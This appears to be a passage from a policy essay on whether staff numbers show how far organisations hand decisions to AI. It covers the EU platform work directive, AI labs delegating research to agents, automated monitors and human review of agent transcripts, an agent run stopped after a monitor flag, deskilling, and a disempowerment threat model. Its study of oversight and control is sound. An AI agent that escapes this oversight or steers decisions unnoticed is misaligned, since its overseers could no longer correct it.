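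Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, citing EUobserver). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

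Germany's upper house of parliament asked the government for a bill and proposed requiring delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. When subcontractors employ the couriers, a platform can direct thousands of people through its app while having few of them on its own payroll.

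The directive still lets platforms leave most everyday decisions to software, such as allocating orders and shifts, as long as they inform workers and meet their other duties. It does not cover hospitals or warehouses that use similar software to manage ordinary employees, although the EU's general restrictions on solely automated decisions apply there too.

The duty to employ enough reviewers is one case where headcount is a useful check. Suppose a platform's software proposes 10,000 suspensions a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 17 full-time employees at 150 hours each. A single reviewer would have less than a minute for each suspension.

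## AI companies that delegate research to AI agents

AI companies delegate research tasks to AI agents, which are systems that can work through many steps without help, such as writing code, running an experiment and reporting the result. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much they delegate. Few other employers release such figures, so these companies are useful for testing whether staff numbers reflect delegation. They are also unusual employers, because they build the agents they use.

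### Staff and agents at Anthropic

At Anthropic, staff numbers and delegation rose together. In the table below, the June staff count is Revelio Labs' estimate in *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, and the September count is from the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The May figure for code is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the other figures on Claude.

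| Month in 2026 | Employees | Delegation to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Claude "leads" under 1% of AI research and development |
| May | – | Claude writes over 80% of new code |
| June | About 4,750 | – |
| August | – | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development, and about 30,000 agents run at once |
| September | About 5,300 | – |
| November | – | Claude writes over 90% of new code |

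According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, the company had between five and six running agents for every employee by late summer. Yet it had tripled its staff in a year and was still adding technical posts.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior staff fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. Technical teams' share of the workforce also fell, from 61% to 56%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

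These shares fell while the total grew quickly, so even the number of junior technical staff probably rose. If the company had 1,000 employees before it tripled in size, it would have had 610 technical staff, 128 of them junior. With 3,000 employees and the new shares, it would have 1,680 technical staff, 235 of them junior. This calculation is rough because the periods do not match exactly.

腾讯科技 reports that in an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Without AI, the company's staff might have grown even faster. This effect is not visible in the headcount, which leaves out the people managers decided not to hire.

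Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that AI makes staff more productive. This is a reason to be cautious about the study's productivity claims, but it hardly affects the staff count, which the company also had to give in its filing.

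### Automation levels

The 26% figure comes from a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI proposed for grading how much of a task AI does alone.

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists to a lesser or greater degree | Most of the work | (included above) |
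| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the choices and join the parts together | At least 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve | About 26% |
| AL5 | Does the whole task | Nothing | None |

Anthropic published the 26% figure and a share of over 90% for AL3 and above. The 64% is the difference between them.

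To produce the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude therefore graded its own part in the work. If it mistook an engineer's detailed instructions for a general request, it would assign AL4 to a task that belongs at AL3. Having staff grade a random sample of the same tasks would show how often this error occurs.

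The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for who makes decisions. At AL3, an engineer who wants a faster training program chooses which parts to rewrite and asks Claude to rewrite them. At AL4, the engineer asks for a faster program, and Claude chooses the parts, tests several versions and presents the best one. The engineer keeps formal authority in both cases by approving the result, but at AL4 may never learn which alternatives Claude rejected. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore good evidence that many small technical choices moved from employees to Claude while staff numbers grew.

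An average can also fail to show that AI leads some research from start to finish. Suppose a company has ten research projects of ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If AI leads two or three tasks in every project, people make choices in all ten. If it leads every task in two projects and six tasks in a third, people's only role in those two projects is to supervise. The index is 26% in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

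### Agent workdays and code changes

OpenAI's main figure is the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation. The ratio was 3.1 by mid-August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that an agent workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves.

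The ratio also doesn't measure staff numbers. It would be 5.7 whether OpenAI's research staff stayed the same size between August and November and its agents' running time rose by 84%, or the staff grew by a tenth and running time roughly doubled.

Anthropic's comparable ratio, which covers only interactive agents (those that employees direct themselves), was 6 to 1 in August. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the staff study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation and reports that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. If the 6 hours include this waiting, agents actively work for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. A ratio of hours can therefore rise because employees open more sessions and leave them idle.

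The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of who decides what the code should do, because a person can steer a change without typing any of it. An engineer who tells an agent which fault to fix and rejects its first two attempts has steered the change, though the agent wrote every line. Google DeepMind came closer to measuring control by counting the code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute. About 88% did, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's report that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code.

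### Doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide delegation into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. Companies have delegated most of the work, such as writing research code and generating training data. They have also delegated much of the review. At Anthropic, for example, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed code change for faults before it enters the codebase.

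Decisions are the part of research that AI companies have delegated least to AI agents. These include which questions to investigate, which experiments to run, and whether to authorise steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or the release of a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The opening summary of Pistillo and colleagues' report says that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the report's detailed evidence does not support this. In that evidence, senior staff still give consequential approvals, and the signs of change concern research direction.

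Anthropic published results in April 2026 from a project in which a group of Claude agents took over part of the work of directing research. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents decided what to try next, which is a large part of a researcher's job. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

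Anthropic has also tested how good Claude is at such choices. Its researchers collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a person took an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's step or the model's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Because the researchers picked moments when people had gone wrong, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than people overall. But the better Claude's suggestions become, the less reason employees have to work out the next step themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model of a well-informed subordinate predicts.

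### How much agent activity do people review?

Automated monitors check what Anthropic's agents do, and a few cases reach a person. Each week the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts, the records of an agent's actions, for closer examination. People read about 50 of them. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. From this Pistillo and colleagues calculate

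total transcripts = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 to 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 50 million to 100 million a week

share that people read = 50 ÷ 100 million to 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.00005% to 0.0001%.

The figures cover only dedicated safety review on the company's most-used internal platform. Engineers also check the code an agent has just written, but those checks are not among the 50. The percentage is therefore a sound measure of how rarely people outside the project look at what an agent did, but it greatly understates how much agent work people see.

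Staff numbers somewhat limit this kind of review. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, Anthropic would need at least 208,000 full-time employees to read them all, about 40 times as many as it has. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 417 employees, or 8% of its staff, and reading 50 would take one person about a day. The company could have people read 50 transcripts a week or all 100,000 flagged ones with the same 5,300 employees, so its headcount doesn't show which it does.

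Software also approves most individual actions. A real-time monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed over a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Most of the billion decisions were presumably trivial, such as opening a file. But nobody could have approved them all by hand, so people's control depends on the rules they give the monitor.

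### Is a falling headcount a sign of automation?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for AI companies to track, including the number of AI researchers by team and seniority. They treat a fall in this number as a sign of more automation, since a few researchers with AI could do what used to take many. They also warn that funding, the labour market or a change of strategy can affect the number, and that it may stay high or even rise as long as research still depends on something only people can do.

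With these qualifications, a fall in headcount is weak evidence of automation, and a steady or rising headcount is almost no evidence against it. Suppose that staff numbers fall in 20 of every 100 companies that automate heavily, and in 10 of every 100 that do not, because some lose funding. If a company is initially considered equally likely to be in either group, a fall raises the probability of heavy automation from 50% to 67% (20 ÷ 30), while no fall lowers it only to 47% (80 ÷ 170). These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most companies that automate keep their staff.

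Anthropic fits this pattern. Its technical workforce grew while Claude took on more of the research, so the growth was not a sign of less automation. Its total headcount also grew, but that is not quite the right measure because Chan and colleagues exclude sales, legal and other business staff.

Automation can even increase the number of research staff. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days for work that agents could do and 10 for people to choose directions and judge results. If agents do their part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and the human part rises from a tenth of the time to more than half. An extra person who can make those decisions is then worth more to the company. The staff study found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, as one would expect if human decisions were delaying the agents' work.

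The company might then delegate the decisions too, because they take up a larger share of the project once agents have sped up the rest. At the start, delegating the 10 days of decisions would have shortened the project from 100 days to 90. Now it would shorten the project from 19 days to 9. Pistillo and colleagues expect the pressure to delegate decisions to grow as more of the process runs at machine speed. Headcount could therefore stay high until shortly before a company delegates its decisions, and fall only afterwards, much as the number of bank tellers fell long after cash machines had spread.

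Chan and colleagues also use headcount to measure how many people are available to oversee AI. For this purpose, a fall in headcount is a more reliable warning, because fewer researchers have fewer hours for checking. A rise is reassuring only if the work to be checked grows more slowly than the staff, and at Anthropic the work grew faster. 腾讯科技 reports that total agent hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026, though Bot Mutiny dates this to May. By August, interactive agents alone were running for six times as many hours as employees worked.

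### Time, spending and permissions

Several other measures that Chan and colleagues propose are more closely related to decisions. One is time allocation, for which software would record how long researchers spend on tasks such as designing experiments, instructing agents and reviewing their output. Anthropic has published a simpler version, which shows that employees now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10% a year earlier.

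More time spent managing agents does not necessarily mean closer supervision. At 22%, an employee spends about 13 minutes of each working hour managing agents. Spread over six agent hours, that is about two minutes for each hour an agent runs. In the research organisation, with 19 agent hours, it would be about 40 seconds if researchers spend the same share of their time managing agents. As with human minutes per decision, a figure this low means nobody can be following the work closely. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so most evidently do not read it all.

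Time records also need to show what people did with the time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Staff might use those meetings to choose research directions or to review plans that agents have already drawn up.

Capital share is the part of a company's research spending that goes on computing power:

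capital share = spending on computing ÷ total research and development spending.

A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it raises its computing budget to $1.8 billion and keeps the same researchers, the share rises to 90%. This could mean that agents are doing more of the research, but it could equally mean that the researchers chose to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore also want to know how much computing the company uses to run AI internally. Even with that information, the measure would show how much work agents do, not what they decide.

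Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff at each important decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. A company could add these questions to the form that managers already sign.

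This is the most relevant of the 14 measures, but it depends on people noticing and admitting AI's influence. In Anthropic's trial with the secret coin flip, specialists mostly followed their agent's preference but seldom mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations, and that companies will consider the answers highly sensitive. Asking what AI supplied, which a manager can check against the documents, is likely to get a better answer than asking how much AI mattered.

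A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take alone, which need a person's approval and which they may not take at all, so it does not rely on anyone's memory. If a company lets agents start experiments without asking, the list changes that day, even if the company employs the same people. The list records only formal authority, so it would not show whether researchers approve every experiment an agent proposes.

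Pistillo and colleagues would add the amount of computing power that agents may use on experiments without approval. This resembles the spending limit that Bloom and colleagues used to measure plant managers' authority. If an agent's limit rises from 100 to 10,000 processor hours, it can pursue much larger ideas of its own without approval. A company should also report the combined limit for agents that can work together, because 1,000 agents with a limit of 100 hours each could run a single experiment of 100,000 hours.

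They also ask companies to list the decisions that people will always make, however capable AI becomes, and to describe any case in which an agent made one of these decisions. The list might include large training runs, releases and any weakening of the monitoring. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which. Pistillo and colleagues would use seeded-error tests to check whether people are rubber-stamping these decisions.

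### From a warning to a remedy

The right to stop an agent is of little use if people exercise it too late. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose to measure how long it takes to get from an agent's action to a remedy:

time to remedy = time until a monitor flags the action + time until a person reviews it + time until someone fixes the problem.

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after another two and a half hours. Because most of the delay came after the review began, more reviewers might not have helped much. The company would need to know whether the reviewer took that long to understand the problem or lacked the authority to stop the run.

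The number of reviewers matters more when many warnings arrive together. If an incident led to 5,000 flagged transcripts and staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. They would presumably work faster in an emergency or get help from colleagues. But the total headcount would not show how much faster the review would go, because that depends on how many employees know how to read such transcripts and can leave their other work.

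### An outside assessment

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

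A doubling of the pace is much smaller than the increase in the company's code changes per engineer, which rose about fivefold between December 2025 and the staff study. Evidently, either much of the additional code did not improve the models proportionately, or other steps held the research up.

METR also found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". This supports the view that people at Anthropic still decided what mattered most in the research, even as Claude led a quarter of the work. However, researchers who get help from AI may also be following its suggestions, so the finding does not show how independently they made those decisions.

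Outsiders could check only part of this. Pistillo and colleagues note that the published assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway through. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give several independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could sample approvals and ask to see what the person who signed each one had read, what alternatives the agent had offered and how often that person had refused.

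## Whether the remaining staff could take decisions back

If an employer keeps its staff after automating their decisions, they could in principle go back to deciding cases themselves if the software fails or applies an unlawful rule. An employer that had dismissed them would first have to recruit and train replacements. A stable headcount is therefore somewhat reassuring even when software decides nearly everything, but only if staff still have what they need to resume the work.

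| What staff need | In a benefits office | How they can lose it while headcount stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Officials can judge a claim without a recommendation | They stop practising, and new recruits never learn |
| Information | They can read the applicant's documents | The data go straight into the software |
| Time | They have enough working hours for the caseload | The caseload grows after automation |
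| Legal power | Their decisions are valid | A new law leaves them no choice, as with Dutch speeding fines after 1990 |
| A working process | They can send letters and payments with the software off | Every payment runs through the software |

An experienced official with plenty of time still can't decide a claim if the documents are out of reach.

### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

Much of the debate about lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unassisted examinations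 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Differences between patients may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which patients had an unassisted examination. Neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile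 with a real loss of skill.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and attentive when the AI was off. Attention might return faster than skill, but that would not help patients examined on the first day without AI.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

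| | Before AI | With AI | After they stopped using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss.

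*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. Routine use of AI for a few months has therefore not been shown to cause lasting loss of skill, but a benefits office may leave decisions to software for ten years.

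### Pilots after years of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though few practised without automation. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. Only one completed the navigation test without a significant error, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off a landing.

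The researchers also secretly made an altimeter show the wrong height and disabled the automatic warning. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and those five strayed from their assigned altitude. The equivalent in a benefits office would be an official who can still fill in every form but can't work out why two income records disagree.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure the loss of skill directly. Pilots in their study whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following what the automation does may help preserve skill. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, found that recent practice predicted manual flying performance better than total experience. Long service is therefore not good evidence that employees could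 resume a task they no longer perform.

Practice can slow the loss of skill and reverse some of it. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reviews research in which simulators helped surgeons maintain skills when they had few operations and regain skills they had lost. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons keep up their ability to work without AI and that hospitals test it periodically, as airlines do with pilots.

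### Engineers and new recruits

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Some worried about losing the skills needed to write and criticise code. One said that solving a hard problem by hand had taught them how the whole system worked, whereas Claude now took them directly to the answer. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work requires the skills that people may lose by relying on it.

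Others disagreed. One engineer admitted getting worse at software engineering but thought "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another said that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning, and some deliberately solved problems without Claude to keep their skills. Employees gave these opinions to their own employer without anonymity, and nobody tested their skills. At the time, employees used Claude in about 59% of their work. They have probably had less practice since, because Claude now writes nearly all of the company's new code.

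A senior engineer said they would worry more if they were at the start of their career, and experiments give this worry some support. *When AI performs, what remains? (2026)* describes a trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored about 50% in a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. In another experiment, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised their practice grades by 48% but lowered their exam results by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm, and cautions that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss.

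Staff turnover can make an office less able to take decisions back, even if experienced employees forget nothing. Suppose that 5% of an office's 60 employees leave each year and the office replaces them all. Ten years after the software takes over, the office will still have 60 employees, but about 40% of them will have joined since then and may never have decided a case without it.

### Working without the system

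An attack on hospital computers can stall work even when staff have kept their skills. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, affected at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The National Audit Office reported that the NHS had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000, although the attack lasted about a week. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally.

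Ireland's Health Service Executive switched off its systems after a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021. Staff lost access to electronic patient records and laboratory systems and went back to pen and paper. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, the service had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications, according to PwC's independent review.

These systems mainly stored information and passed it on. Doctors could still diagnose patients and had the legal power to treat them, but they lacked information and a working process. An agency whose software also makes the decisions could face the same problems, and its staff might also be out of practice and have too many cases to handle by hand.

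### When does delegation become disempowerment?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe and the barriers that might prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned about people permanently losing the means to change objectives, rules and authority. They argue that delegating decisions is not in itself disempowerment, because people routinely delegate while keeping those means.

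In a benefits office, changing the objective could mean putting fast payment ahead of preventing overpayments. Changing the rules could mean altering which income counts, and changing authority could mean having officials decide refusals again. Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider a legal right to make these changes enough, and ask whether delegation is reversible in practice. An organisation may have the right to switch off a system but be unable to do so because essential services would stop. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures make switching off less disruptive.

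This criterion can rank agencies differently from a count of who decides today. Suppose one agency lets software decide 95% of its cases, but its own staff maintain the rules and regularly practise deciding cases by hand. Another automates only 40%, using a supplier's software that none of its employees can change or replace. The first agency has automated more decisions, but its staff could take them back more easily. Reversal was easy at Zhou's hospital, where doctors had never stopped examining patients themselves. The hospital tried an AI tool for colonoscopy for three months, found no significant improvement and did not continue with it.

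Reversibility alone is too lenient a test. Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, yet the department spent years pursuing people for unlawful debts. People with open cases need to know who decides now, and they may have no say in whether the agency returns decisions to staff. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence should be distributed among people.

It is also difficult to prove that a loss is permanent, because an agency that can't decide cases by hand today could still hire and train people. An early warning system would therefore have to track how much time and money it would take to resume human decisions, and whether both are rising.

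### A manual-operation drill

Suppose the 60-person office, which now receives 300,000 cases a year, loses its software. If each case takes 60 minutes by hand and an employee works 100,000 minutes a year,

staff needed = 300,000 × 60 ÷ 100,000 = 180

share of cases they could decide = 60 ÷ 180 = one third.

In three months the office would receive 75,000 cases, decide 25,000 and have 50,000 waiting. It might get through a short failure of the automated system by prioritizing applicants with no other income, but it would need another 120 employees to return permanently to human decisions. Headcount is useful here because, together with the caseload, it sets an upper limit on what staff could take back.

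The real figure would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that all 60 employees can decide a case properly, work as fast as officials did before automation, and drop their other duties, including appeals and enquiries.

| Assumption | Cases decided in a year | Share of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 employees decide cases, at 60 minutes each | 100,000 | 33% |
| Only 40 can decide a case to the required standard | About 67,000 | 22% |
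| Those 40 are out of practice and need 90 minutes | About 44,000 | 15% |

The agency can replace these assumptions with measurements by running a timed drill. For a day, a random group of employees decides copies of recent cases with the software switched off. The agency records how long they take, and experienced officials check the results without knowing who made each decision. The drill also shows what share of staff can decide a case unaided to the required standard. Using copies avoids delaying anyone's benefit, but the agency should also process a few live cases by hand to find out whether it can still send letters and payments.

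Asking staff whether they could cope without the software is not a reliable test. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Results with the software on are also misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants later did worse without AI than their results with it had suggested.

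Airlines' experience suggests how such drills can go wrong. Leonidov notes in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025) that pilots' regular checks usually include only brief manual flying, and that the rules do not require practice between the annual checks. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which 30% admitted to knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. According to some comments, pilots avoided flying by hand because a deviation might show up in the airline's monitoring data. An agency that punishes slow or mistaken decisions in a drill could discourage practice in the same way.

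### Changing the rules and leaving a supplier

Staff who can decide cases by hand may still be unable to change how the software decides them. An agency should count the people who have permission to change its decision rules, access to the code and enough knowledge to change it safely. If only two people qualify and both work for the supplier, the agency depends on the supplier for every change. It can test the count by asking staff to change an income limit in a copy of the system and timing how long they take to get correct decisions from it. This test would be especially useful for old systems like the Dutch child benefit and tax programs, whose decision rules are hard to isolate.

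The supplier's contract determines how easily the agency can leave. The important terms are the notice period, the cost of leaving, whether the agency gets its data and decision rules in a form another system can use, and whether the supplier must keep the old system running until a replacement is ready. If a supplier can withdraw its software after 12 months' notice but the agency needs 18 months to build a replacement, the 60 employees would have to decide cases by hand for six months. Even if all of them could work at the old speed, they would decide 50,000 of the 150,000 cases that arrived, leaving 100,000 people waiting.

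## Combining the measures into an indicator

An agency that plants errors, runs drills and logs how it closes cases gets half a dozen figures, which may not all move in the same direction. To get an early warning from them, it has to know how they relate to each other. One approach is to calculate how much power the rules give each person and each system. Another is to place measurements of people's actual behaviour side by side.

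### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The central idea here is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can fix the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member. On a three-person committee that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition. All three together are also decisive, but not minimal, because if one left, the other two would still be decisive.

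Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Suppose any two of a bank's five managers can approve a loan. If the bank gives this power to the director alone, the minimal coalition shrinks from two people to one. If it instead requires one manager and a favourable score from a model, the minimal coalition still has two members, but one of them is the model.

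In their model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. An organisation can take people out of decisions (human disenfranchisement) or give a system a share in them (AI enfranchisement). A system can also choose which options people see (the agenda control that Boudreaux describes). Only disenfranchisement could show up in staff numbers, and only if the people removed from decisions also left the organisation.

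The erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave that state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decision procedures would be costly and complex.

The number of minimal coalitions means little without their size and composition, and having only one is not necessarily a bad sign. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has just one, made up of all twelve jurors, and any of them can prevent a verdict. If the only minimal coalition were a single minister, power would be extremely concentrated, but a person would still hold it.

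### Three officials and a system

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures each member's power under a group's decision rules. Members can join a coalition one at a time in many different orders. In each order, one member's arrival first enables the coalition to decide. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member's arrival does this.

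Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority. They can join a coalition in six orders (3 × 2 × 1), and the second to join always completes the majority. Each official is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

The agency then introduces a system whose choice stands unless all three officials object. A group can now decide if it contains the system and at least one official, or all three officials. The four members can join a group in 24 orders. If the system joins second or third, it completes a decisive group, because one or two officials cannot decide without it. If it joins first, the next official completes the group, and if it joins last, the three officials have already done so. The system is second or third in 12 of the 24 orders, so its index is 1/2. The officials share the other half equally.

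| | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 3 | 3 |
| Minimal coalitions | Any two officials | The system and any one official, or all three officials |
| Minimal coalitions without the system | 3 | 1 |
| Index of each official | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Index of the system | – | 1/2 |

Each official has lost half of their formal power, although nobody has left. Previously, two officials who agreed could settle any appeal, but now they also need the third official or the system.

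The index depends only on the rules, so it is still 1/2 even if the officials never object and the system has complete real authority, deciding every appeal. The index also leaves out whether the officials object to the same cases. If each objects to 10% of the system's choices and they judge independently, all three object to only one choice in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they always object to the same cases, they overrule one in ten.

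Anthropic's trial with the secret coin flip is a more extreme example. Each specialist had the sole right to choose, so the specialist's index would be 1 and the agent's 0. Yet Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preference changed the probability of a choice by 72 percentage points.

Agenda control is also easy to miss. Suppose a system shortlists three of 100 grant proposals and three officials choose one of them by majority vote. Each official has an index of 1/3, the same as if the system did not exist. To detect the system's control, an analyst would have to check which coalitions are decisive for each proposal. Any two officials can fund any shortlisted proposal, but no group of officials can fund any of the other 97.

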